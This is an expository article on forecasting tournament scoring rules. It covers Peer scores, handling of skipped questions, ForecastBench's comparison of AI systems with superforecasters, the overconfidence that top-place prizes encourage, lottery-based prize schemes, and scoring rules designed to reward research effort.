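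Disagreeing with a confident crowd is also risky. In the last row, the forecaster loses 17 points if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely, and gains 139 if it doesn't. Someone who is right to doubt the crowd will usually score slightly worse than everyone else and occasionally much better. It takes a lot of questions to distinguish them from someone who just likes to disagree.

Relative scores also fail to reward work that everybody does. Suppose every forecaster spends a week researching a question and they all move from 50% to the same well-founded 80%. The sponsor has a much better forecast, but each forecaster's Peer score from then on is zero. Metaculus averages scores over time, so whoever gets to 80% first can earn points until the others catch up, but if everyone finishes at the same time, nobody earns anything for the week's work.

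### Filling in the missing answers

Comparing forecasters on the same question doesn't settle how to treat the questions they skipped. A common solution is to assign each skipped question a standard score, and the choice of score affects who gains from skipping.

Metaculus ranks people in tournaments by adding up their Peer scores, with zero for every question they didn't forecast. A zero treats them as if they had matched the average participant, which overrates weak forecasters and underrates strong ones. If Metaculus is hiding other people's forecasts, people who know they are less informed than the others do best by skipping the question. When they skip it, the average of the remaining forecasters rises, and some of those forecasters may now be below it.

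Metaculus's site-wide Peer leaderboard pads short records with zeros, so someone who averages +20 over 15 questions ranks below someone who averages +12 over 30. This is somewhat sensible, because the first person may just have been lucky. But the rule treats 15 closely related questions the same as 15 unrelated ones, though the unrelated ones are much better evidence of skill.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, compares each person's Brier scores with the median. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) explains how the site calculates this Accuracy Score. For each day when a person has a forecast in place, the site subtracts the median Brier score of that day's forecasters from the person's own. It then adds up these differences and divides by the total number of days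 the question was open, so a day without a forecast counts as if the person had scored the median.

In their example, four people forecast a two-day question, and the event happens. The scores below use the version of the Brier score that counts both outcomes and runs from 0 to 2.

| Forecast | Days in place | Accuracy Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Both | −0.50 |
| 75% | Second only | −0.25 |
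| 25% | Second only | +0.25 |
| 25% | Both | +0.50 |

The person who said 75% early rightly beats the one who said it late. But the person who said 25% late beats the one who said it early, despite having had more time to improve their forecast. Schuler and colleagues regard this as a flaw. It is hard to avoid if gaps count as the median, because anyone doing worse than the median improves their score by forecasting less.

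They propose filling each gap with the worst possible score, 2, and giving more weight to errors made close to the deadline. This encourages people to start early, but it also rewards uninformed guesses. Someone who knows nothing can forecast 50% and reduce their daily loss from 2 to 0.5, three-quarters of the improvement a perfect forecast would bring.

Another option is to give each skipped question a fixed forecast, such as 50%, and score that. As with a baseline of 50%, an honest forecaster then can't expect to gain by skipping. This method discourages selective skipping better than the others here, but it also penalizes people with little time. If common knowledge puts an event at 2%, someone who leaves the question blank gets a loss of 0.25, when they could have entered 2% in seconds and usually lost almost nothing.

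A rule that makes a partial record look terrible could drive away people who would have answered only the ten questions they know about. That may matter more to a public website than to a research tournament, because such a site becomes more useful as people make more predictions, as Aguirre argued about Metaculus. A site with few forecasters may therefore prefer to let people be somewhat selective about which questions they answer.

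### Estimating difficulty and skill together

Item response theory, which test designers developed for educational exams, estimates how hard each question is and how skilled each person is at the same time. In a common version for questions with right and wrong answers, the chance that a person answers correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's skill, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones. If skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If skill is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3.

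A computer looks for the values of θ, a and b that best fit everyone's answers. If people who do well on other questions get one wrong, its estimated difficulty rises, and so does the estimated skill of anyone who got it right. For probability forecasts, researchers replace right and wrong answers with a version of the Brier score. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that these models give more weight to questions that reveal more about skill, and can also adjust for when people made their forecasts.

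The method seems to work better than raw averages. Bo and colleagues used three years of Good Judgment Project data to estimate people's expertise. Their estimates predicted the same people's fourth-year Brier scores better than the raw Brier scores from the first three years did. This is a good test because a ranking that mainly reflected who had picked easy questions should do poorly when the questions change.

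A standard model summarises a forecaster's skill in one number. Suppose a specialist in Korean politics answers only questions about Korea, and gets them right when most people get them wrong. The model will give her a high skill estimate, and a sponsor might then trust her on questions about Brazilian inflation. The estimate can mislead in the same way if people answer only when they have inside knowledge. The model assumes in effect that they would have done as well on the questions they skipped, after allowing for difficulty. Merkle and colleagues' extended model uses people's choices of questions as evidence, but it has no data on the forecasts they never made.

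These models are also awkward for paying people, because nobody can work out what a forecast will earn until someone fits the model after the tournament. Each person's forecasts also influence the estimated difficulty of the questions, so using a proper score as the input doesn't guarantee that honesty maximises the final estimate. It is probably better to pay people by a simpler rule and use the model to decide whose forecasts to trust.

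### Comparing AI systems with people

AI forecasters inevitably face different sets of questions, because developers keep releasing new models. A model released in 2026 can't be fairly tested on questions from 2024, since it may have learned the outcomes in training. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest are generated automatically from data such as inflation rates and share prices. The superforecasters it compares them with answered a single set of questions in July 2024.

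ForecastBench originally ranked all forecasters by ordinary Brier scores. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that this worked only while all the forecasters answered the same questions. In 2025 they introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's loss on that question.

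For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier loss of the market price on the day forecasts are due. For questions generated from data, ForecastBench assumes that each loss is the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and estimates both. Suppose models A and B answer one set of questions, and B's average loss is 0.05 lower than A's. B and C answer another set, and C's average loss is 0.02 lower than B's. The method estimates that C's loss would be 0.07 lower than A's on the same questions, even though A and C never answered any in common.

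In each round, ForecastBench fills missing forecasts with 50%, and a model must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's code and data. A developer therefore can't improve a model's ranking by having it answer only the easy questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports that the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. This is good evidence that some adjustment is better than none, but simulated forecasters may not differ from one another in the ways that people and AI systems do.

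The adjustment for market questions also seems too large. Dominus found that when the market's loss on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's loss was only about 0.07 higher. Since ForecastBench subtracts the whole 0.10, the average forecaster looks better on questions where the market's loss was high. Forecasters who could choose their questions would therefore have a reason to pick uncertain ones, whereas an average Brier score gives them a reason to avoid such questions. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted loss only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

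A larger problem is that the superforecasters and the newer models have not answered any of the same questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had compared superforecasters with GPT-4.5, then the best model on the leaderboard, entirely by extrapolating through other models. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, argues that claims about AI overtaking superforecasters will remain hypotheses until both answer the same questions at the same time with the same information. Hatch's company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. For market questions, the comparison also assumes that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If the markets have become more accurate, today's models face a harder test than the superforecasters did.

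In 2026 ForecastBench began reporting results on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better and guessing 50% every time scores 50. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported in April that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. An AI system called Cassi overtook them on 29 June, and by 11 August it led by 76.6 to 75.6, according to Dominus. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters. Its test of Cassi gave a p-value of 0.41, so a lead at least as large would be quite common if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate.

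The superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points between April and August even though their forecasts had not changed. ForecastBench converts scores to the new scale by adding the market's average loss back to each adjusted loss, and that average rose by 37% as new questions resolved. Scores from different months are therefore not comparable, even for the same forecaster. The conversion also involves a square root, and the Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that the resulting index is not automatically proper, though it says this doesn't affect the ranking.

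Forecasters can earn much of a good score on market questions by copying the market price. ForecastBench gave the superforecasters, and most of the AI systems on this leaderboard, a market price from ten days before the forecasts were due. Dominus calculated that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9, and that three-quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no better. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to showing a real advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should let researchers compare them with current models on the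 same questions.

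## How prizes for the top places reward overconfidence

Most tournaments rank forecasters by score and give money or a title to those at the top, rather than paying everyone according to their score. The Good Judgment Project, for example, named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and paid for their travel to a conference. Even if the score on every question is proper, someone who wants the prize is trying to outrank other forecasters rather than get the highest average score.

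Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one prize goes to the best score on that single question. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one reports 100% while the others stay honest, that person wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Even someone who reports 0% while the others stay honest wins 30% of the time, three times the honest share, despite believing that 0% is far too low.

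A lone report of 71% would also win 70% of the time, but then someone else could report 72%. The forecasters keep outdoing one another with more extreme reports until they reach 0% or 100%. In one stable result, seven people report 100% and three report 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning, and nobody gains by switching.

Anyone who reads a single forecaster's report of 100% will be badly misled. A sponsor who only wants the average might not mind, because the reports still average 70%. Some exaggeration can even help, since a simple average of honest forecasts is often too cautious, but a sponsor who has honest forecasts can correct for this afterwards.

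### Catching up and staying ahead

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied two forecasters who care about both their own score and beating each other. They found that a competitive forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe. This can make well-calibrated people look overconfident, but a decision maker who knows about the exaggeration can correct for it.

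Even a small prize can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely, expects a rival to report 90%, and earns $100 minus $100 times their Brier loss. An honest report beats the rival only if the event doesn't happen, so it has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 91% wins if the event happens, which raises that chance to 80% and lowers the forecaster's expected earnings by only $1.21. Exaggerating is therefore worthwhile if the bonus for the better score is more than about $2.

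Some forecasters deliberately tailor their entries to finish in the top places. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science website Kaggle to predict US college basketball games. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

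People who are ahead have the opposite incentive. MacKay was leading York's first World Cup tournament with a few games left, so he replaced his own probabilities with more cautious ones that nearly matched the bookmakers' odds, which the person in second place had been submitting all along. MacKay won by 0.002 in average Brier score. He concludes that forecasters should have to submit all their forecasts in advance. That prevents people from reacting to the leaderboard, but it wouldn't have stopped Landgraf, who only had to guess what the others would do.

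*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that these tricks can help a forecaster win even when there are many questions, contrary to what many people assumed. In the paper's example, one expert knows whether each event has a 90% or a 10% chance, and everyone else knows nothing and says 50%. If the expert reports honestly, she beats the others only if more than 70% of the events go the way she considers likely. If she softens her forecasts to 70% and 30%, she needs only more than 60%. These thresholds are the same however many questions there are.

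But softening her forecasts gains her very little. With 32 questions, it reduces her chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. An expert who cared at all about her reputation for accuracy would probably not bother. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two closely matched forecasters will be nearly honest if they are uncertain enough about each other's reports. They don't expect this result to hold with three or more good forecasters, because each then has to beat the luckiest of the others, which takes an unusually high score.

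### Why the best forecaster often loses

Prizes for the top places can go to less accurate forecasters even if everyone reports their honest beliefs. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best forecasters never won.

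This happens because the best forecasters give nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate people make different errors from one another, and in a large crowd some will happen to err in the direction of what actually occurred. Aldous gives the example of 100 fair coin flips. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and has a total Brier loss of exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected loss of 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Among hundreds of such people, the lowest loss is likely to be around 23.

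Asking more questions helps, but slowly when there are many contestants. MacKay calculates that the chance of a forecaster who is 10 points off beating a perfect one falls from 16% over 100 questions to 2% over 400. But if a hundred people each have a 2% chance, at least one of them is still likely to beat the perfect forecaster. In the coin-flip example, quadrupling the number of questions only about halves the winner's typical error.

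Aldous's result depends on some forecasters being extremely accurate. When he raised everyone's error by 10 points or more, better forecasters became more likely to win, though less so than one might expect. He also assumed that contestants make independent errors. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so real contests may produce fewer lucky outliers than his simulation did.

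The paradox gives accurate forecasters a reason to distort their forecasts. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it forecast honestly and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two of its five forecasts.

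They also simulated ten yes-or-no questions with a group of skilled forecasters who picked the question closest to 50% and changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random. This group reached the top five more often than any other, including equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly. A question near 50% is the best one to gamble on, because the honest answers are all near the middle and either extreme has a good chance of beating them. Prizes for the top places can therefore draw people to hard questions, but the extreme answers people give to those questions may contain no information.

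### Other problems on forecasting sites

Sempere and Lawsen found several other ways that forecasting sites rewarded the wrong behaviour. Some, such as rewarding forecasters for avoiding hard questions to protect their average or for copying the crowd, come from how the sites score skipped questions. Others come from competition.

Anyone whose score depends on beating others has a reason to keep useful information private. Eight of Metaculus's ten leading forecasters had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One forecaster in the top ten said they had started commenting less because not sharing was better for them. A Metaculus tournament with a $50,000 prize pool attracted few forecasts in its first round. The organisers then required at least three comments from each participant in later rounds, but people could meet that requirement without revealing anything valuable.

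A dishonest forecaster could also open extra accounts and fill them with terrible forecasts to make their main account look better by comparison. On the betting site PredictIt, people even invented polls. After one suspicious poll in 2017 showed the musician Kid Rock beating Senator Debbie Stabenow, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63.

The most surprising problem was on Good Judgment Open, which averaged each person's daily scores over the time until a question resolved, even if it resolved early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question closes as a "no" after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2 weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. A forecast made in those two weeks therefore counts 26 times as much when the event happens, so someone who believes the chance is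 10% gets the best expected score by forecasting 74%.

The solution is to divide by the full planned length of the question, as Metaculus already did. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during the IARPA tournament but other participants voted against correcting it. Good Judgment's private platform for superforecasters already used a proper scoring rule.

Metaculus has since fixed or reduced some of the problems. It has replaced its old points total, changed how it divides prize money, and begun hiding the community forecast at the start of many tournament questions. It had worried that someone could write a program to copy that forecast, share the program with ten friends and take most of a prize pool. But its tournaments still rank people by how much they beat each other, so good forecasters have a reason to keep quiet, and fake accounts with bad forecasts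 would still raise everyone else's scores.

### Metaculus's squared prizes

From 2021, Metaculus divided prizes using an exponential formula, under which a few extra points could multiply someone's winnings. According to Metaculus' *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores*, one person sometimes won more than 90% of the prize pool, which discouraged everyone else. In March 2024, Metaculus switched to a simpler rule that adds up each person's Peer scores, counting skipped questions as 0. People with a negative total get nothing, and the others share the prize pool in proportion to the square of their totals.

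Squaring point totals encourages good forecasters to answer every question. Five more points raise the square of a 100-point total by about 1,000 and the square of a 500-point total by about 5,000, so the people with the most to contribute have the strongest incentive to keep answering.

Squaring the totals also rewards luck. Suppose a forecaster is no better than the competition, and their total is distributed symmetrically around zero with variance v. The squared total averages v, but half of that comes from negative totals, which earn nothing, so the expected squared total that counts for prizes is v/2. If the forecaster doubles the standard deviation of their total without lowering its average, they expect to win four times as much.

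In practice, exaggerating lowers a forecaster's average score, which limits how much someone can win by gambling alone. If everyone else gives the same well-calibrated forecasts, a person who knows nothing more than they do can expect to win at most about as much as a steady total of 74 points would earn. This limit is about the same for 50 questions as for 500, while a skilled forecaster's total keeps growing with more questions.

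Metaculus says that its rule is "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions. The argument is that one more question changes a large total only slightly, and over such a small range the squared total rises almost in a straight line. An increase in the expected score therefore raises the expected prize almost proportionally.

To see how many questions are enough, suppose that on every question, everyone else says 50% and one forecaster correctly believes 65%. The table shows which report maximises this forecaster's expected squared total if they give the same report on every question. The figures apply when the questions are independent and the forecaster's winnings are a small part of the prize pool.

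| Number of questions | Most profitable report | Increase in expected squared total over honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | about 120% |
| 49 | 71% | about 19% |
| 400 | 66% | about 0.5% |

Metaculus's defence is right for its largest tournaments. Its contests for AI forecasting bots have 300 to 500 questions and a prize pool of $50,000, and entrants gain almost nothing by exaggerating. The defence is less convincing for smaller tournaments. Metaculus's *Q2 2024 Quarterly Cup* (2024) had 49 questions, and its successor, the Metaculus Cup, opens about four questions a week for four months. A 19% gain is large enough to tempt a forecaster who is good at mathematics.

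Related questions increase the incentive to be overconfident. If 50 questions come in ten groups of five, and the five in each group always resolve the same way, the incentives are the same as with ten questions. Metaculus often gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others. This stops one topic from dominating the tournament, but each group of five still provides only one independent result.

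Metaculus also stopped paying prizes below $50 in tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, to save on administration. Someone on course to win $40 now gets nothing unless they reach $50, so they have more reason to take a risk.

The squared rule is still much better than fixed prizes for the top places. Metaculus used fixed prizes for a 2024 contest with the blogger Scott Alexander, paying $1,000 for first place, $200 for fifth and nothing for sixth. Metaculus noted that this differed from its usual prizes, which it said align with proper scoring. Under the squared rule, someone in sixth place can still gain by researching a hard question, and an honest forecaster who beats the crowd on it can expect a larger prize. But the rule also rewards exaggerating disagreements with the crowd, especially in short tournaments.

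### Lotteries that keep forecasters honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest with one winner can't give a strict incentive for honesty unless it picks the winner partly by chance. On a single yes-or-no question, a given report can win always, never, only if the answer is yes, or only if it is no. Since a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, some of them must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of those probabilities has no reason to report it rather than another. The same is true with more questions, because the number of possible cases is still finite.

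Their solution is to give better forecasters a better chance in a lottery. It adapts a payment rule from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, which pays each person their own score minus the average of everyone else's. For one question and n forecasters, the lottery, called ELF, works as follows:

1. Score each forecast from 0 to 1, for instance as 1 minus the Brier loss.
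2. Start each forecaster with a 1/n chance of winning.
3. Subtract the average of the other forecasters' scores from each person's own score, divide the difference by n, and add the result to their chance.
4. Draw the winner using these chances, which always add up to 100%.

A forecaster's chance of winning rises linearly with their own score, and their report doesn't affect the others' scores, so the report with the best expected score also gives the best chance of winning. In the example of ten people who believe 70%, a lone report of 100% now has a 9.1% chance of winning, compared with 10% for an honest one. The lottery also works for people who dislike risk, because there is only one prize and everyone wants the highest chance of getting it.

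*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three people forecast an event that has a 50% chance of happening. Alice, the best forecaster, says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. If the prize goes to the best score, Alice can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. Under ELF, she is the most likely winner, with a 39% chance compared with 31% for each of the others, but she will probably still lose.

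The best forecaster is much less likely to win when there are more entrants. Under ELF, no one's chance can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of forecasters, so with 100 forecasters even a perfect one has at most a 2% chance. This limit still applies when there are several questions, because ELF averages each person's chances across them.

ELF removes the reward for bold guesses on hard questions, but it also gives people almost no incentive to research them. Suppose 100 people compete on 50 questions for $5,000, and one of them could do research that would move a forecast from 50% to either 90% or 10%. The research would reduce their expected Brier loss on that question by 0.16 and raise their expected winnings by 16 cents.

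Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. Forecasters have an incentive to be honest only if they learn nothing about one question from the others, and the organiser can't draw any winners until all the forecasts are in. Neither version can use the log score, which has no lower limit, so Metaculus couldn't simply apply them to its existing scores.

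I-ELF needs a great many questions. Frongillo and colleagues consider a perfect forecaster competing against others who are always completely wrong. With 100 forecasters and 100 questions, the perfect one expects to win two lotteries. The other 99 expect to win about one each, but at least one of them will probably win four or more. Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of questions required grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters.

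They propose a different lottery that gives up perfect honesty. It uses each person's total score over all the questions, and makes their chance of winning proportional to

e^(η × total score),

where η is a number the sponsor chooses. If η is small, no single question changes anyone's chances much, so the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with the score on each question. Frongillo and colleagues prove that forecasters then have no good reason to report anything further than 4η from their real belief. The number of questions needed now grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, which is also the best possible rate when everyone is honest.

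This is a big theoretical improvement, but it helps little in a tournament of ordinary size. If the sponsor sets η at 0.0025, reports should stay within one percentage point of the truth. But over 400 questions, a forecaster whose average Brier loss is 0.1 lower than a rival's, a very large difference, would be only 1.1 times as likely as the rival to win. Raising η to 0.025 increases that to 2.7 times, but guarantees only that reports will be within ten percentage points of the truth. The proof requires about 166,000 questions for a 95% chance of choosing someone within 0.1 of the best of 100 forecasters. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the proof covers the worst case.

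A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen online that the company had tried lottery prizes and found them somewhat helpful. He also thought it important not to give most of the reward to the top few. Sempere and Lawsen warn that if a lottery gives everyone nearly equal chances, people have little reason to do more than copy the community forecast, but if it strongly favours the leaders, people again have an incentive to exaggerate.

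## Paying for the research behind a forecast

Research is worthwhile for a forecaster only if they expect it to raise G, their expected score when they report honestly, by more than the research costs. Proper scoring rules with the same limits on payments can reward the same research very differently, so a sponsor who wants the research done has to choose among them.

Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, studied a forecaster who can make an estimate more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision. The sponsor can't check the cost or the precision. It wants to keep down the sum of its payments to the forecaster and its losses from planning with a poor forecast. Osband found that making forecasters compete tends to help the sponsor much more than designing contracts that lead them to reveal how expert they are.

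*Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* (Clemen, 2002) treats the scoring rule as a contract. Under some conditions, a sponsor can set a strictly proper rule so that an expert gathers exactly as much information as the sponsor wants. But the sponsor needs to know a lot about the expert's costs, which Clemen saw as a reason to keep experts on staff rather than hire outside consultants.

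### How many practice flips a rule pays for

In Neyman and colleagues' coin model, a forecaster can pay for practice flips before predicting the flip that counts. The model can be used to calculate how much work a scoring rule will lead the forecaster to do. Every practice flip costs the same, and at the start every bias of the coin is equally likely. After n practice flips with k heads, the forecaster's probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is 1/2 before any flips, 2/3 after one flip that lands heads, and 3/4 after two flips that both land heads.

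Suppose the sponsor uses a quadratic rule with G(x) = x² + (1 − x)², which is 1 minus twice the expected Brier loss. With no practice, G is 1/2. One flip moves the forecast to 2/3 or 1/3, where G is 5/9, so the first flip raises the expected reward by 1/18. The second flip has a two-thirds chance of repeating the first result. If it does, G rises to 5/8. Otherwise the forecast returns to 50%, where G is 1/2. The average of G after two flips is 7/12, so the second flip adds only 1/36.

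If each flip costs 0.03, the forecaster flips once and stops, because a second flip would add less than 0.028. If each costs 0.018, the forecaster flips twice, then flips a third time only if the first two results differ, because the third flip adds 0.020 if they differ but only 0.015 if they match.

After many flips, the next one adds roughly

x(1 − x) G″(x) / (2n²),

where x is the forecaster's current probability and G″(x) measures how sharply G curves there. Because the gain falls with the square of n, making all the payoffs four times as large only doubles the number of flips. The forecaster's typical error falls with the square root of the number of flips, so halving the error takes four times as many flips and sixteen times the payoffs.

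Neyman and colleagues use this to rank scoring rules by an "incentivization index":

Index = ∫₀¹ (x(1 − x) / G″(x))^(1/4) dx

For each possible bias, the formula divides the coin's unpredictability by the curvature of G and takes the fourth root, then averages the results over all biases. When flips cost little, the forecaster's average error is about 0.95 times the index times the fourth root of the cost per flip, so a lower index is better. Neyman and colleagues proved this for costs close to zero, and their simulations suggest that it also works at ordinary costs.

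The rules compared here pay the same on average to someone who knows the coin's bias, and pay nothing for an answer of 50%. A lower index means a smaller average error, and the index is 0.279 for the quadratic rule, 0.260 for the log rule and 0.253 for the best possible rule. Switching from the quadratic rule to the best one therefore reduces the average error by about 9%. The sponsor could get the same improvement by keeping the quadratic rule and paying nearly 50% more.

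The best rule outperforms the quadratic rule on coins that nearly always land the same way. The forecaster's error is about half as large on a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, but about 19% larger on a fair coin. A sponsor who mostly wants help with close calls should therefore prefer the quadratic rule, even though it does worse on average. Neyman and colleagues also design rules for sponsors who care much more about large errors than small ones. These give forecasters little reason to distinguish 98% from 99% and more reason to distinguish 50% from 51%.

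The model resembles some real forecasting quite closely. Weather services often run a simulation 5 to 100 times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs produce rain. Each extra run corresponds to a practice flip, since it uses computing time and improves the estimate slightly.

### A bet on one side of the starting probability

Often a forecaster only has to decide whether to do one piece of research. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the scoring rule that gives the strongest incentive to do it when every payment must be between 0 and 1. Without a limit there would be no best rule, because the sponsor could always strengthen the incentive by doubling the payments.

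Suppose the forecaster starts at 50%, and the research will move them to either 25% or 75%. The best rule is a simple bet in which the forecaster says whether the event is more or less likely than 50%, and gets 1 if the outcome agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The research raises the expected payment from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of 0.25. If the sponsor instead pays 1 minus the Brier loss, the research raises the expected payment from 0.75 to 0.8125, a gain of only 0.0625.

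The graph of G for this bet is a V with its point at 50%. The limits on payments restrict how much G can bend in total, and the V bends only at 50%, the forecaster's probability before doing the research. Under the Brier score, the bending is spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

No other rule within the limits can do better. For any such rule, straight lines from the value of its curve G at the starting probability to the curve's two ends never fall below G, because G is convex. A rule based on these lines therefore stays within the limits, and it pays an informed forecaster at least as much as the original rule and an uninformed one the same.

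When the starting probability isn't 50%, the sponsor adjusts the two prizes. If the base rate of a storm is 10% and the top payment is $100, the forecaster can say "higher" and get $100 if the storm comes, or say "lower" and get about $11 if it doesn't. Someone who knows only the base rate expects $10 either way. The sponsor needs to know the starting probability to set up the bet, but not how far the research might move it.

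The drawback is that the bet doesn't distinguish a forecast of 60% from one of 90%. When the starting probability is 50%, the bet is the same as a scoring rule that Gneiting and Raftery gave as an example of being proper but not strictly proper.

The sponsor can fix this by mixing in a strictly proper scoring rule. If the Brier-based payment makes up a tenth of the total, the research is still worth 0.23, and only an honest report maximizes the expected payment. But someone who believes 90% and reports 60% loses only 0.009 in expected payment, so they have little reason to think hard about the exact number.

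Some sponsors don't need the exact probability. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, explains that every proper scoring rule matches the payoffs of some decision, and the payoffs of every decision give a proper scoring rule. The bet matches a choice between two actions that are equally good at the starting probability. If an oil company will drill whenever the chance of oil is above 50%, it doesn't matter whether its geologist thinks the chance is 60% or 90%. The difference matters a great deal if the company has twenty sites and can afford to drill only three.

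The bet also gives forecasters little reason to keep working. In the coin model, the first practice flip raises the expected payment by 1/6 under the bet and by 1/36 under a Brier-based rule with the same limits. A second flip on its own adds 1/72 under the Brier-based rule but nothing under the bet. After one head, another flip can raise the forecaster's probability of heads or return it to 50%, but it can't make tails the better bet.

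### When the sponsor can't predict what research will show

A bet offered at the wrong probability can completely remove the incentive to do research. Suppose the sponsor offers a bet at 50%, but the forecaster already thinks the event is 80% likely, and research would move that estimate to 70% or 90%. The forecaster will bet that the event happens whatever the research finds, so the research is worth nothing to them. Under the Brier-based rule, it is worth 0.01. With a bet at 80%, it would be worth about 0.06.

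Li and colleagues prove that if the best-placed bet makes research worth c, the Brier-based rule always makes it worth at least c². Although c² can be very small, they also show that no rule chosen without knowing the starting probability can guarantee more than 32c².

In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) consider a sponsor who knows only a range of possibilities for what the research might reveal, and who wants the strongest incentive in the worst case. They limit the forecaster's expected payment rather than each payment, so their results can include the log score, which has no lowest value. If there is only one possibility, the best rule is again a V. If there are several, G has several straight pieces, which amounts to offering the forecaster a choice of several bets.

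Familiar scoring rules are optimal when forecasters can refine their beliefs in ever smaller steps. Chen and Yu show that the quadratic rule is optimal if the sponsor knows little about the steps except that they are small. Its G curves equally everywhere, so a small shift in belief is worth the same wherever the forecaster starts.

For repeated coin flips, the log score is the best rule for protecting against the worst case. Its curvature, 1/(x(1 − x)), cancels the x(1 − x) in the formula for the value of the next flip, so the incentive to flip again isn't especially weak for any kind of coin. Neyman and colleagues get a different best rule because they minimise the average error.

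### Several questions at once

Li and colleagues became interested in the problem because the quadratic rule had failed to make students work hard enough at peer grading, in which students mark each other's assignments. The sponsor here is a teacher, who scores each student's predictions of the marks that the course staff would give. The rule might fail because students can score well without reading the assignments. If they know that essays usually meet 80% of the items on a marking scheme, they can enter 80% for every item and expect to earn 0.84 of a possible 1.

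Li and colleagues show that scoring each item in a marking scheme separately and averaging the scores can greatly weaken the incentive to read the essay. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no items, each equally likely to be met or not, and reading the essay has a 10% chance of settling each one. If the teacher averages ten separate bets, reading the essay raises the expected payment by 0.05. If students can choose one item to be scored on after reading, reading raises it by 0.33, because they have a 65% chance of knowing at least one answer for certain.

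Letting students choose makes sense when one piece of work, such as reading the essay, informs every answer. It works less well for unrelated forecasting questions, because people would research whichever question was quickest to settle and have no reason to be careful about the others.

In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) consider two kinds of scoring rule for tasks that each need separate work. One adds up the scores for all the tasks and limits the total to between zero and the budget. The other pays the full budget to anyone who gets enough answers right and none wrong.

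Suppose a sponsor has $1,000 for ten yes-or-no questions that all start at 50%. It could pay $100 for each correct answer, or pay $1,000 only if all ten are correct. The table shows the most that research on each question can cost before forecasters are better off researching fewer than ten.

| Chance that research reveals the answer | $100 for each correct answer | $1,000 for ten correct answers |
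|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 | just under $100 |
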